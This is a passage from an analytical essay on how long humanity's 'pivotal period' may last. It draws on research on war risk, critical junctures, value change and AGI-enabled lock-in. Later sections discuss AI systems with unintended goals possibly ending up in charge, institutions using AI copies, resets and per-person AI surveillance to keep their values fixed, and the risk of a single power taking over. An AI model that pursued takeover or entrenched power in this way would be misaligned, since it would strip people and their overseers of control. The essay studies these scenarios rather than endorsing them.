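A result can also be evidence without being statistically significant. Suppose someone thinks the yearly chance of a systemic war is equally likely to have stayed at 2% or fallen to 0.5%. The world had a 19% chance of avoiding such a war for 81 years at the higher risk and a 67% chance at the lower one. The absence of a systemic war therefore favours the lower risk by a factor of about 3.4, so this person should become about 77% confident that the risk has fallen. That is encouraging, but it is far from showing that geopolitical danger is ending.

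Anyone who says the danger is ending therefore has to rely mainly on causes, such as nuclear deterrence, trade or the spread of democracy. Clauset points out that each of these can reverse, since alliances break down and democracies become dictatorships. Nuclear weapons also make the older record less useful. They may have made wars between great powers rarer, but they have made the worst possible war much deadlier, and most of the 95 wars happened before anyone had them. If the old pattern still held, there would be a 43% chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War.

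Determining statistically whether the long peace was luck could easily take longer than the pivotal period. If AI settles the world's future within a few decades, there will not be enough data by then to tell.

### Short openings with long legacies

Average turnover also doesn't account for the possibility that a few moments matter far more than the centuries around them. Political scientists call these moments *critical junctures*. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines them as relatively short periods in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect some later outcome. Constraints on leaders loosen, which gives them more options, and what they choose then limits what their successors can do.

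An empire's effects can outlast it. Paris introduced an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it across much of Europe. His empire lasted about a decade, but most of the continent still drives on the right. A dataset of empires' life-spans would include that decade but not the lasting change in traffic rules.

Capoccia and Kelemen measure how critical a juncture is by combining two things. One is how much the choices raised the probability of the outcome. The other, which they call *temporal leverage*, is how long the effect lasted compared with the juncture itself. They suggest this formula:

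$$\text{criticalness} = \frac{P_1 - P_0}{1 - \ln P_1} \times \ln\frac{T_1}{T_0}$$

Here $P_0$ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and $P_1$ is its probability afterwards. The juncture lasts $T_0$, and $T_1$ is the time from the end of the juncture to the outcome. A decision that raises the probability from 10% to 60% scores 0.33 on the first part of the formula, while one that raises it from 90% to 95% scores only 0.05. Capoccia and Kelemen offer the formula to make historians' arguments clearer, and don't expect anyone to calculate actual scores.

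They also insist on naming the institution in question, because a crisis for one may leave another untouched. The settlement after the Second World War shows why. Here are three parts of it, with the opening measured from the start of formal talks or, for Germany, from its surrender:

| Part of the settlement | Length of the opening | How long the result lasted | Legacy divided by opening |
|---|---|---|---|
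| Permanent seats and vetoes at the UN | 14 months, from August 1944 to October 1945 | 81 years so far | 70 |
| Fixed exchange rates linked to gold through the dollar | Three weeks in July 1944 | 27 years, until August 1971 | 450 |
| The division of Germany | Four and a half years, from May 1945 to October 1949 | 41 years, until October 1990 | 9 |

All three had a short opening followed by a longer legacy, but the post-war order did not close or end on a single date. The permanent seats on the UN Security Council kept their veto through the rise of a new regime in China and the fall of the Soviet Union. Beijing took over China's seat in 1971, and Russia took over the Soviet Union's in 1991.

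The ratios also depend heavily on the start date chosen for the opening. The exchange-rate system lasted the shortest time but has the highest ratio, because the conference that created it was brief. British and American officials already had draft plans in 1942, and counting the opening from then lowers the ratio from 450 to about 11.

By this measure, the pivotal period could be almost any length. If choices made during the period shape the next million years, it could last 10,000 years and still have a ratio of 100, higher than that of the UN seats. But political scientists have never studied a legacy that long. *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies* assumes that every legacy eventually ends, which people who worry about lock-in deny.

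Capoccia and Kelemen give two reasons to doubt that a very long period could be a single juncture. First, their concept doesn't fit slow, cumulative causes. If safety came from centuries of rising wealth, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, it would grow steadily more likely without any brief period in which choices mattered unusually much. Second, the longer a juncture lasts, the more likely it is that some old or new constraint will take away people's freedom to choose.

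At Arbesman's average lifespan for an empire, about 45 empires could rise and fall one after another in 10,000 years. Each could undo much of what the last had decided, as the Allies undid the political order that Germany had imposed on Europe. A pivotal period that long would look more like a series of openings than a single one, and most of their legacies would end long before the period did.

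## How quickly values change

Governments and values can change independently, so the turnover of states is weak evidence of how long people can influence humanity's values. That opportunity lasts until the values settle, and some of them have changed quickly. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) reports that more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage in 1972. Three decades later, so few people held this view that the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, dropped the question.

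### Changing minds and replacing generations

Opinion can shift quickly when people change their minds. It can also shift because older people die and younger people with different views take their place, but this happens only as fast as people age.

Suppose adulthood runs from 18 to 80, with equal numbers of people at every age. Each year, new adults then replace about 1.6% of the total. If 20% of existing adults hold some view, 80% of everyone who turns 18 from now on holds it, and nobody changes their mind, support rises by about one percentage point a year. It takes 31 years to reach 50% and 62 years to finish rising. A country that prefers 60-year-old leaders waits 42 years for the first one from the new generations. (Much longer lives, or minds with values set by design, would break this clock.)

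The political scientist Ronald Inglehart spent decades testing whether values change this way. *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (Inglehart 2008) starts from a 1970 survey in which people in six Western European countries chose between goals such as fighting rising prices and protecting free speech. Inglehart called those who put economic and physical security first "materialists" and those who put self-expression and quality of life first "post-materialists". Materialists outnumbered post-materialists by more than 12 to 1 among people aged 65 or older, but post-materialists were slightly ahead among people under 25.

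A single survey can't show what causes such a gap. Perhaps people grow more materialist with age, in which case the young of 1970 would end up like their grandparents and society as a whole wouldn't change. Or perhaps people keep the values they formed while growing up. Cohort analysis tests this by following people born in the same years through many later surveys. Each group should drift towards materialism if ageing is the cause, but stay roughly where it started if upbringing is, apart from temporary dips when inflation is high.

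Inglehart found no general tendency for birth cohorts to become more materialist over 35 years, and most became slightly less so. Materialists outnumbered post-materialists by four to one across the six countries in the early 1970s, but by 2006 post-materialists were slightly ahead. However, because a person's age is always the survey year minus their birth year, this method can't rule out that a steady trend affecting everybody hid an equally steady effect of ageing.

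This shift also seems to have an end. By 2006 the youngest Europeans were no more post-materialist than the generation before them, which Inglehart attributes to stagnant incomes, youth unemployment and cuts to the welfare state. He expected generational replacement to keep moving values in the same direction for about two more decades, until the surveys no longer included anyone who grew up before the war. The first post-war generation reached adulthood in the mid-1960s, so the change would take a little over 60 years, or about one adult lifetime. But Inglehart expected countries such as India and China to begin the same shift later, if they kept getting richer, so the change would take much longer worldwide.

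Kiley and Vaisey looked for people changing their minds. They compared two models of how somebody answers the same question at different times:

$$\text{settled: } y_t = U + v_t \qquad\qquad \text{updating: } y_t = y_{t-1} + v_t$$

Here $y_t$ is a person's answer at time $t$, $U$ is their fixed disposition and $v_t$ is whatever influences them at that time. In the settled model, a new influence wears off and the person returns to $U$, whereas in the updating model it permanently changes the starting point for later answers.

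Three interviews with the same person are enough to tell the models apart. For example, 2,259 people said three times over four years whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Between the first and second interviews, 257 of them switched. If all these switches were temporary or mistaken, we would expect about 129 people to repeat their new answer at the third interview, and 147 did. The difference is about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, who seem to have changed their minds permanently.

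Kiley and Vaisey ran a similar test on 183 questions about beliefs and behaviour, asked between 2006 and 2014. They found no evidence of lasting change on 75 of the questions. On most of the rest, less than 1% of people changed permanently, and no more than 5% did on any question. When the young and old differed, the young were usually the ones still changing.

These figures may understate the effect of persuasion, although they make replacement look like the main cause of change. If 1% of adults changed their minds every two years, always in the same direction, 20% would have changed in 40 years, about half the change that replacement produces in the example above. The test also misses any shift that moves everyone equally. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six surveys that followed people for much longer, and argues that adults can still change after major events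 in their lives.

Some views clearly change faster than one generation replaces another. In Gallup's polls, American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 60% in 2015, or 1.7 percentage points a year. Kiley and Vaisey found that many individuals changed their minds about it, whereas support for legalising marijuana, which also grew quickly, rose mainly because younger generations replaced older ones. They point out that political leaders were publicly changing sides on gay marriage at the time. Inglehart (2018), in *Cultural Change, Slow and Fast*, suggests that the wish to fit in also matters, because it holds change back while an old norm is dominant but speeds change up once a new norm takes over.

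People have to talk about an issue for opinions on it to change quickly. *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* (2024) finds, across several cultures, that the replacement of older generations by younger ones explains more of the change in opinion on sensitive subjects than on other subjects. It is therefore reasonable to assume by default that values change over decades, with exceptions for issues a society is arguing about.

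### Whether the world's values are converging

Values could settle if everybody came to agree, but between 1981 and 2022, the 76 countries that took part in the World Values Survey more than once moved further apart on 27 of 40 values. The spread between national averages grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on the importance of obedience in children.

Between each country's first and most recent surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. Rich Western countries have generally become more tolerant of individual choice, while average tolerance in Africa and Asia has changed much less. Neighbouring countries, meanwhile, have become more alike in their values.

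Forty years of growing differences between countries' values are as consistent with a temporary divergence as with a permanent split. In the early 1980s, most people in nearly every country condemned homosexuality, so national averages had little room to differ. If every country eventually moves from disapproval to approval but some start decades earlier, the differences first grow and then shrink. Most of the divergence also came in the earlier rounds of the survey, and it has since slowed.

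Views on smaller matters show more sign of moving in a common direction. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* draws on judgements from 25,422 people in 90 societies about which behaviour is appropriate in ordinary situations. But a common direction doesn't show where the world's values will end up, and neither set of surveys gives a date by which they would stop changing.

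### The pace over centuries

Surveys cover less than a century, so a longer record has to come from something other than opinions. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) compares 573 measured changes in artefact features, such as arrowhead length and pot thickness, with 503 changes in the bodies of animals. Over 1,000 years, a typical artefact dimension changed by 42% and a typical animal dimension by 6%.

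Perreault also found that change looks faster when measured over short intervals. In a single year, the typical artefact changed by 2.2%. If it had kept changing at that rate in the same direction, it would have been more than three billion times its original size after 1,000 years. Long-run change is much smaller because fashions reverse and there are practical limits to how thick a pot can be. In Perreault's data, total change grows roughly with the 0.4th power of time, so ten times as many years bring only about 2.5 times as much change. If a quantity moved up or down at random, its total change would grow slightly faster, with the square root of time.

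Moral beliefs and modern culture may change differently from pots. A later study by Armand Leroi's team looked at products such as pop songs and cars and found that they changed no faster than many animal populations. Inside Science reported Perreault's objection that these animals are a poor comparison for humans because they have a new generation about once a year. His warning about short intervals probably still applies to values, so multiplying 40 years of survey trends by ten is likely to exaggerate how much values will change in 400 years.

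The abolition of slavery is the best-known case of a large moral change over a longer period. In the 1730s Benjamin Lay, a Quaker living near Philadelphia, protested so fiercely against slave-owning that his fellow Quakers expelled him. In 1758 their yearly meeting began to discipline members who bought or sold slaves, and in 1776 it banned all members from owning slaves. Nine of the 12 founders of the British campaign against the slave trade in 1787 were Quakers. Britain outlawed the trade in 1807 and passed a law to end slavery in most of its empire in 1833. Brazil, the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery, did so in 1888.

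Brazil abolished slavery in 1888, 101 years after the British campaign against the slave trade began and 130 years after Philadelphia Quakers decided to discipline members who bought or sold slaves. Persuasion was only part of the cause. Britain also used its navy and treaties to press other countries, and the United States fought a civil war.

MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that abolition depended on particular people and events, and could easily have gone differently. Slavery was still profitable when Britain turned against it. The Netherlands was also rich, commercial and largely Protestant, but it had only a small abolitionist movement and kept slavery in its colonies until 1863. MacAskill draws on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, who links the British campaign to the loss of the American colonies, which made Britons keen to prove their moral worth. MacAskill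 thinks a world with today's technology could plausibly still have had widespread legal slavery.

Critics can reply that slavery was challenged in several places at around the same time. Vermont banned adult slavery in 1777, and enslaved people in Haiti began a successful revolution in 1791. Perhaps industrial economies would have given up slavery eventually. But Nazi Germany, which was also industrial, used millions of people as forced labourers in the 1940s, so industrialization alone doesn't guarantee abolition.

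If MacAskill is right, the crucial opportunity for the campaign against slavery lasted perhaps a few decades around the 1780s, and the following decades were spent spreading the result. This is only one case, and people remember it because the campaign succeeded. Nobody has a list of equally good moral campaigns that failed, so it can't show how often such opportunities occur.

### Values that seem to last for centuries

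Some research suggests that values hardly change. *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn, 2013) tested the old idea that use of the plough shaped beliefs about women's role in society. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than hoeing, so societies that used ploughs tended to leave fieldwork to men, and the resulting beliefs may have persisted after people stopped farming. The descendants of those societies have less equal attitudes about gender today, and fewer of their women are in paid work, politics and business. The paper reports the same pattern in attitudes among immigrants' children raised in the same country.

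When the Black Death reached Germany in 1348, people in many towns blamed Jews for the plague and murdered them. Voigtländer and Voth found in *Persecution Perpetuated* that nearly 600 years later, in the 1920s, attacks on Jews were six times as likely in those towns as in places without such a massacre. The pattern was weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration.

A difference in values between towns fades unless each generation passes most of it on. If a fraction $\rho$ survives each generation, $\rho^n$ is left after $n$ generations. For a tenth of the difference to survive 600 years, or 24 generations of 25 years, $\rho$ has to be about 0.91. If $\rho$ were 0.5, only about one part in 17 million would remain. Children share their parents' opinions only loosely, so families can't have preserved the difference alone. Churches, local customs and neighbours must have helped, which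 fits the finding that newcomers and trade weakened the pattern.

Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, thinks many such results could be statistical accidents. Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, both in their history and in how people live now. Medieval heresy trials and average incomes today would therefore both vary gradually across a map, and two maps like this often match by chance even when they are unrelated. Kelly generated pairs of random maps and compared them at 200 points. When places more than about a third of the map's width apart no longer resembled each other, nearly half of the pairs appeared to be related by the usual test, which should give a false positive only 5% of the time.

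Kelly found that only about a quarter of 27 published results held up. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, applied an improved method to 30 studies and found two significant at the usual 5% level and two more at 10%. If there were no real effect, the chance of seeing a link at least as strong would be 18% or 28% for the plough, depending on the correction, and 7% for the medieval massacres.

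The legacies may still be real despite these figures. Conley and Kelly say that history's influence could be overwhelming or trivial, and that the available data aren't enough to tell which. The evidence from immigrants' children helps a little, because they live in the same country and share its present-day laws and economy. But their parents often came from countries that neighbour each other, so the problem remains. The massacre study holds up better than the plough study, though neither is strong evidence on its own.

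Even if both legacies are real, they are compatible with rapid change, because these studies measure differences between places, not the overall level. Suppose support for women working is 20% in one country and 40% in another, and a century later it is 60% and 80%. Both countries have changed greatly, but the gap between them is the same. Something similar seems to have happened in Germany. According to medieval.eu, medieval massacres clearly predicted the Nazi vote in 1928, predicted it less well in 1930, and stopped predicting it as the party gained mass support. A difference between towns that had lasted six centuries disappeared from the voting figures within a few years, while the country's overall vote shifted greatly.

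Alesina and colleagues warn against concluding that only history matters. Even the strongest of these legacies is brief by the standards of the pivotal period. If each generation keeps 91% of a difference, half of it is gone after 180 years and about 98% after 1,000. To shape values for the next million years, people today would need something far more durable than customs that parents and neighbours pass on.

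### MacAskill's molten glass

MacAskill thinks values can become more durable with time. In *What We Owe the Future* he compares society to molten glass, which a glassblower can shape while it is hot but which sets as it cools. One of his examples is the US Constitution, which gained 11 amendments within six years of taking effect but only one in the past 50 years.

Ancient China is closer to what MacAskill worries about. From around the sixth century BC, while rival states fought for control, Confucians, Legalists, Mohists and others competed for influence over rulers. The state of Qin conquered its rivals in 221 BC and tried to suppress most of these schools. The next dynasty, the Han, adopted Confucianism in the second century BC, and candidates for government posts were still studying Confucian texts in 1905. Values had been open to change for three or four centuries, and the Han dynasty's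 choice lasted about 2,000 years.

If the whole world followed China's pattern, the pivotal period would last until something fixed humanity's values in place, but the comparison doesn't show when that would happen. In China, conquest fixed them, and it might have come a century earlier or later. If fixing humanity's values took a worldwide state, Taagepera's historical trends would put that more than 1,000 years away. MacAskill would like values to stay open to change until people understand morality better, but that is a hope about how long the period will last, not an estimate.

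Values may also be less fixed than they look, because rigid texts and institutions can last a long time while people's values change. Confucianism in 1900 had absorbed centuries of argument with Buddhism and was very different from the Han dynasty version. Americans have barely amended their constitution since 1971, but their views on marriage, race and women's work have changed enormously.

### Hanson's cultural drift

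Hanson worries about the opposite problem, that values will keep changing with nothing to guide them. He compares cultures to species. Evolution produces well-adapted animals because there are many varieties, harsh conditions remove the poorly adapted ones, and random changes are slow enough for selection to keep up. Cultures used to meet these requirements. There were a vast number of small peasant communities, and famine, disease or war often destroyed those whose customs served them badly.

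Hanson argues that all three conditions have weakened. Small communities have merged into nations, whose elites are merging into a single world culture. Peace and wealth let societies survive harmful customs for longer, and activists and new technology change values faster than before. The figures on generational replacement support part of this argument. If a society can transform its values within one adult lifetime and a typical empire lasted about 220 years, values could change several times before a rival replaced a culture that had become harmful.

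The World Values Survey poses a problem for Hanson because it shows countries' values moving apart. But Hanson is most concerned about falling birth rates, and countries have clearly become more alike in that respect. The average woman had about five children in the 1960s and has a little over two today, with declines on every inhabited continent. So countries can grow more alike in how people live even as the values people report in surveys move apart.

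Drift alone never finishes, so it can't be used to estimate how long the pivotal period will last. It also makes the period less pivotal, because later drift would undo whatever people achieved now. Hanson does expect an end, however, when shrinking societies give way to insular groups that keep having many children, such as the Amish. The Amish number about 400,000 today and double roughly every 20 years. At that rate they would reach ten billion in about 290 years, or in nearly 600 years if they doubled only every 40. Both estimates assume that the Amish keep almost all their children in the faith while becoming 25,000 times as numerous, and that their own values don't drift in the meantime.

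## When the long-run outcome could become fixed

Families, neighbours and empires have been poor at preserving values for more than a few centuries. Computers can copy information exactly, so AGI might preserve values for much longer. If somebody used it to make the way society works permanent, the pivotal period could end without a catastrophe, and perhaps within decades.

### What counts as lock-in

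The most careful definition of lock-in comes from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). A feature of the future becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain beforehand and much less uncertain afterwards. They worry most about *global value lock-in*, in which the values of everyone with power become locked in. This has to last at least millions of years, but not necessarily forever.

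The uncertainty here is that of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours. This observer knows how often a society in a given state stays in it, but can't predict the weather or the DNA of people not yet born.

In *The Precipice*, Ord instead defines lock-in as key features of civilisation being almost impossible to change. If a ruler could repeal a law at any time but never will, the law is locked in under the newer definition, but it isn't clear that it is under Ord's. MacAskill regards cases like this as central, because people who hold power indefinitely may never want to change course.

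Finnveden and his co-authors admit that the newer definition treats a dictator's hasty decision the same as the settled view of a society that has debated its values for centuries and is still open to argument. Both would end the pivotal period, but the second is roughly what MacAskill hopes a long reflection would achieve.

### How an institution could last for millions of years

An institution that wanted to keep its values forever would have to store them, act on them and stop anyone from interfering. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make all three feasible.

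The Bible preserves some of what its writers thought, but nobody can ask them about a new technology. With AGI, an institution could store whole minds and consult them. These might be digital copies of human brains, or AI systems that had spent a long time learning exactly what the institution's founders meant.

Storing several copies protects against errors. Suppose each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of flipping in any year, independently of the others, and a yearly check resets every copy to the majority value. With three copies, the majority would be wrong about once every 3,400 years. With 35 copies, there is a better than 99% chance that a million billion digits would survive a billion years without an error. Modern error-correcting codes need far less storage than this.

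The calculation fails if one event damages many copies at once, as a meteor would if they were all in the same building. If the copies are spread around the world, only a global disaster or a deliberate attack could do this.

The institution also needs workers who share its goals. AGI could do every necessary job, including policing and defence, but only if somebody knows how to give it the intended goals reliably, which nobody does yet. Finnveden and his co-authors think lock-in requires solving only a fairly easy version of this problem. Human-level AI would be enough, and an institution that already dominated the world could use slow, expensive methods because it could ban rival systems. If the problem proves too hard, they think AI systems with unintended goals would probably end up in charge, and they don't expect ordinary human politics to continue.

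Even an AI that starts with the right values might not keep them. Error correction protects stored data, but an AI that runs a country has to keep learning, and what it learns could change its goals. The paper suggests several safeguards:

- For an important decision, the institution could start fresh copies of the original AI, brief each one differently and compare their answers.
- It could regularly reset its AI workers to a version it had already tested.
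- Copies that had spent little time on a research project could check every new idea from the copies doing the research.

If some argument kept changing the copies' minds, the institution could refuse to consider it. In the extreme case, it could stop all philosophy and all new technology.

Philosophy could also make the future depend less on who wins power. If careful thinkers all eventually reach the same moral conclusions, institutions that keep reflecting on their values might end up with the same ones, whatever they started with. A wide variety of values could then last only among institutions that refused to reflect further.

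The last part of the argument rests on the assumption that one institution has uncontested military and economic power. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten everyone mainly because their dust can block sunlight for years, but AI systems running on nuclear power could wait for it to clear. To prevent rebellion, the institution could assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, eight advanced chips, which together probably matched a human brain's computing power, rented for about $10 an hour, or about $88,000 a year for each person watched. But the price of computing has fallen at least sixfold per decade, and 20 more years at that rate would bring the cost below $2,500 a year.

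The institution probably wouldn't need such close surveillance. It would mainly need to stop people from building extremely destructive weapons or leaving for unsettled parts of space. Cyberattacks are the main uncertainty, since a hack might do more damage where power is centralised.

Finnveden and his co-authors are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because that is compatible with complete stagnation. They think it more likely than not that a society could last trillions of years if it didn't meet aliens. They are less sure that AI could keep its values while it learned, and they haven't ruled out every possible source of drift.

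### What feasibility leaves open

Finnveden and his co-authors describe what AGI would make possible, but they don't estimate how likely anyone is to do it or claim that it could happen immediately after AGI arrives. They repeat Shulman's argument that society will eventually reach a stable state, but how soon depends on how likely that is each year. If the chance is 1% a year, there is an even chance of stability within 69 years, while at 1% a century it takes 6,900 years to reach the same odds.

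They give one reason to expect leaders to invest in stability early. If AGI makes wars and shifts of power happen much faster, human leaders could face centuries' worth of upheaval in their lifetimes, and might strengthen their institutions simply to survive. Once leaders had paid for an international enforcement system, making it last ten times as long might cost little more.

Disagreement between countries looks like a bigger obstacle than cost. But rivals could design AI systems to enforce a compromise, which would help them trust each other. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that such an agreement could remain binding even if both sides came to regret it.

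### Which sources of change could disappear

MacAskill's 2025 essay for Forethought asks why societies have changed so much in the past and which of those causes would survive AGI.

One cause of change is that rulers die, but longer lives alone might not prevent much change. Finnveden and his co-authors mention an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing, evidently because most lose power in other ways. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AGI to imitate his personality, then filling the government, police and army with copies of it. The copies would matter more than Stalin's own survival, because they would also replace the officers who might overthrow him.

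Another cause is that children grow up with different values from their parents. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems, and whoever makes them will be able to choose their preferences. A dictator could create citizens who sincerely supported the regime, and wouldn't need to watch them. Even without a dictator, new generations would stop changing society's values if people everywhere gave new minds the moral views of the day.

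People might also make their own beliefs permanent. A religious believer could make themselves unable to doubt, or a party member could prove their loyalty by making it impossible to abandon. Someone who chose to want to obey a teacher, and to want to keep that desire, would be unlikely to reverse the choice. This affects the long-run future mainly if the people who do it also keep power for a very long time.

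At technological maturity, new inventions would stop upsetting society, but rivals could still fight over what already exists. Hanson's *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) models settlers spreading through space once a million years of research have left little to improve. Maturity is therefore not enough to end competition, and if reaching it takes a million years, it can't explain why the pivotal period would end soon.

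Competition could end if one country, alliance or person became dominant. MacAskill thinks this is fairly likely, because growth in AI capability could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. A takeover wouldn't immediately settle the long-run outcome, because a dictator might later give up power or reconsider their values. But MacAskill thinks a dictator who never has to listen to opponents is less likely to change their mind.

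Power could also remain divided. If star systems are much easier to hold than to conquer, a condition called *defence-dominance*, each group could keep whatever it settled first, and the initial division would shape everything afterwards. That division would favour whoever was most powerful at the time if systems were allocated first come, first served, or whoever was richest if they were auctioned.

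This division could happen surprisingly early. MacAskill estimates that sending small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way, and to every galaxy we can reach, would probably take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. Collecting that much energy would still require an enormous industry in space. The decisive stage might end when the spacecraft left, long before most of them arrived, since reaching the far side of the Milky Way would take tens of thousands of years.

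That assumes later, faster craft couldn't overtake them and that defence stayed easier than attack. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until somebody invented a way to defeat them. The defenders' advantage would fix the outcome only if it lasted until there were no more such inventions to make.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A government could hold power indefinitely without being able to guarantee this at the start. MacAskill describes a world government that is very likely to stay in power for ten years. It uses that time to secure its power for another 20 years, and then uses those 20 to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. After 17 such steps, the government would have lasted more than a million years.

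The first step is easy, because Arbesman's average empire had about a 96% chance of surviving any given decade. But it had only a 24% chance of surviving the 310 years that the first five steps take. A government that wanted to follow MacAskill's path would have to become steadily more secure, which past empires didn't do.

Even if each step lasts twice as long as the one before, a government with a 5% chance of losing power during every step is certain to fall eventually. Its yearly risk halves with each step, but it has only a 42% chance of completing 17 steps. If the chance of losing power per step also halves each time, from 5% to 2.5% and so on, the government has about a 90% chance of never falling.

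*AGI and Lock-in* describes a similar process in which a group first makes society stable for a few decades and then gradually extends that stability to centuries. The group could start before it had all the necessary technology, or even before it had decided which values to preserve. There might be no particular year in which lock-in happened.

The decisive moment could therefore come before anyone can build a permanent institution. MacAskill thinks escape velocity may already be possible, because AGI could arrive within years or decades and a coalition might only have to stay ahead until then.

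MacAskill even suggests that America's founders may turn out to have done this. The values in their constitution have survived in recognisable form for about 250 years, and might last far longer if the United States builds superintelligence first and uses AGI to enforce them. Even if that happens, the founders' decisions, however influential, will not have fixed the future in the 1780s. An observer at the time would have given this outcome a tiny probability, and many later decisions and events could still have prevented it.

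### What it means to settle a third of the future

MacAskill's estimate that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century is the closest thing to a measured rate of lock-in. It is a personal judgement, and the essay doesn't calculate it from the separate mechanisms. Let $V$ be the value of the future and $I$ everything people will know in 2100. Today's variance then splits into two parts:

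$$\mathrm{Var}(V) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(V \mid I)\right] + \mathrm{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[V \mid I]\right)$$

MacAskill estimates that events before 2100 will resolve one third of the uncertainty about the future's value, leaving two thirds unresolved. If that value depended equally on 30 independent coin tosses, ten of the coins would land by 2100.

Uncertainty can also fall because people learn something that was already true, such as whether aliens live nearby. Learning this wouldn't take away anybody's choices. If MacAskill's figure includes such discoveries, events will settle less than a third of the uncertainty.

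MacAskill attributes most of the reduction to causes other than human extinction or AI taking over, so those two account for less than a sixth of today's variance. Extinction settles less than it might seem to, partly because another civilisation could take humanity's place. MacAskill thinks that even if no other species on Earth rebuilt civilisation, there is about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe.

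As a rough guide, MacAskill cites Metaculus forecasts that gave AGI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. If nothing could be settled without AGI, the estimated one-third reduction overall would imply a reduction of about 37% in a century with AGI. MacAskill therefore expects most of the future to stay open even then, which is a more cautious view than the essay's discussion of AGI-enforced constitutions might suggest.

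MacAskill doesn't say what happens after 2100. As an illustration, suppose every century settles a third of whatever is still open. The fraction left after $n$ centuries is

$$\left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^n$$

and half is gone after $\ln 2/\ln 1.5$, or 1.71, centuries. That is a half-life of about 170 years. About 10% would still be open after 570 years and 1% after 1,140. (If the first third goes in the 75 years between MacAskill's essay and 2100, and the same yearly rate continues, the half-life is about 130 years.)

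There is no good reason to expect a constant rate. MacAskill expects explosive growth to bring many of the relevant technologies within years or decades, so most of this century's third might be settled in one short burst. What follows could be slower or faster:

| Share of what remains that each later century settles | Time until half is settled | Still open after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 660 years | 42% |
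| One third | 170 years | 1.7% |
| 80% | 120 years | Almost nothing |

The top row might describe a world that gets through the arrival of AGI with power still widely shared and strong rules against entrenchment. The bottom row could describe one where AGI comes late this century and the struggle for control continues into the next. Both rows start from MacAskill's estimate of one third by 2100, so we can't tell from that estimate whether the pivotal period would last about a century or much longer.

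This is still a big change from 2020, when MacAskill thought the period could last for thousands or tens of thousands of years. If it took 5,000 years to settle half of what matters, the steady rate would be 1.4% per century, and the new figure for this century is about 24 times that. In a summary of the essay, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill puts the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at over one in three.

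The two views are partly compatible. In 2020 MacAskill argued that the most influential people probably live later than today, and the new estimate leaves twice as much to settle after 2100 as before it. The views also use different measures. Variance measures how much is undecided, while influentialness depends on whether anyone knows how to affect the outcome. A great deal could therefore be settled in a century even if nobody alive then could influence it.

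### Whether immortal minds would keep their values

Critics doubt that history gives much support to the idea that societies start out flexible and later become rigid. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls the idea contentious. MacAskill answers that the past was unstable for reasons AGI could remove. That is a fair reason not to extrapolate from old empires, but the case for lock-in then depends on technology that nobody has tested.

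In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 Overcoming Bias post replying to *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson objects that immortality does not guarantee stability. He notes that cities, firms and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age as people do, but it tends to stop working properly over time.

This is a good objection to the simple argument that AGI can't die and so will never change. It is less effective against *AGI and Lock-in*, where the institution keeps comparing its AI systems with the originals, because people in a city can't check with its founders whether it has drifted. The software example does point to a real difficulty, though. Old programs often fail because everything around them has changed while they have stayed the same. Perfectly preserved values might likewise be hard to apply in a world that the people who chose them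 never imagined. An institution could avoid this by stopping the world from changing, but that would take enormous power.

Hanson thinks the only plausible route to such power that MacAskill offers is an AI that rapidly becomes more capable than everyone else combined, and he is sceptical of that scenario. In MacAskill's later essay, a country or alliance turns a modest lead into a decisive one, so no single AI has to overtake the world. The leader would still have to do this before its rivals could copy its methods or attack it.

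Hanson adds that even a power that ruled the Earth would probably meet alien competitors in about a billion years, so nothing would be fixed forever. That hardly affects the length of the pivotal period, because if people's choices today determined the next billion years, later generations would have very little left to decide.

### Competition

Hanson had raised a similar objection to Karnofsky's series. Karnofsky responded with *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), which calls the original treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". Technology could end ageing and natural disasters and let a government see what its people are doing, but it wouldn't obviously stop governments from attacking each other.

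Karnofsky suggests some ways competition could end anyway, though he isn't confident about any of them. A country that automated science only a few months before any other might gain the equivalent of a lead of several centuries. The great powers might instead divide up the galaxy by treaty, or find that space settlements are too hard to attack.

Even continued competition could lead to a fixed outcome. In the future Hanson describes, the population grows until everyone has to work almost constantly to survive. Karnofsky suggests that military competition could fill the galaxy with beings that do little except acquire resources. Individual rulers would change, but the overall outcome would be predictable. Under the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, that could count as lock-in even though nobody had chosen it.

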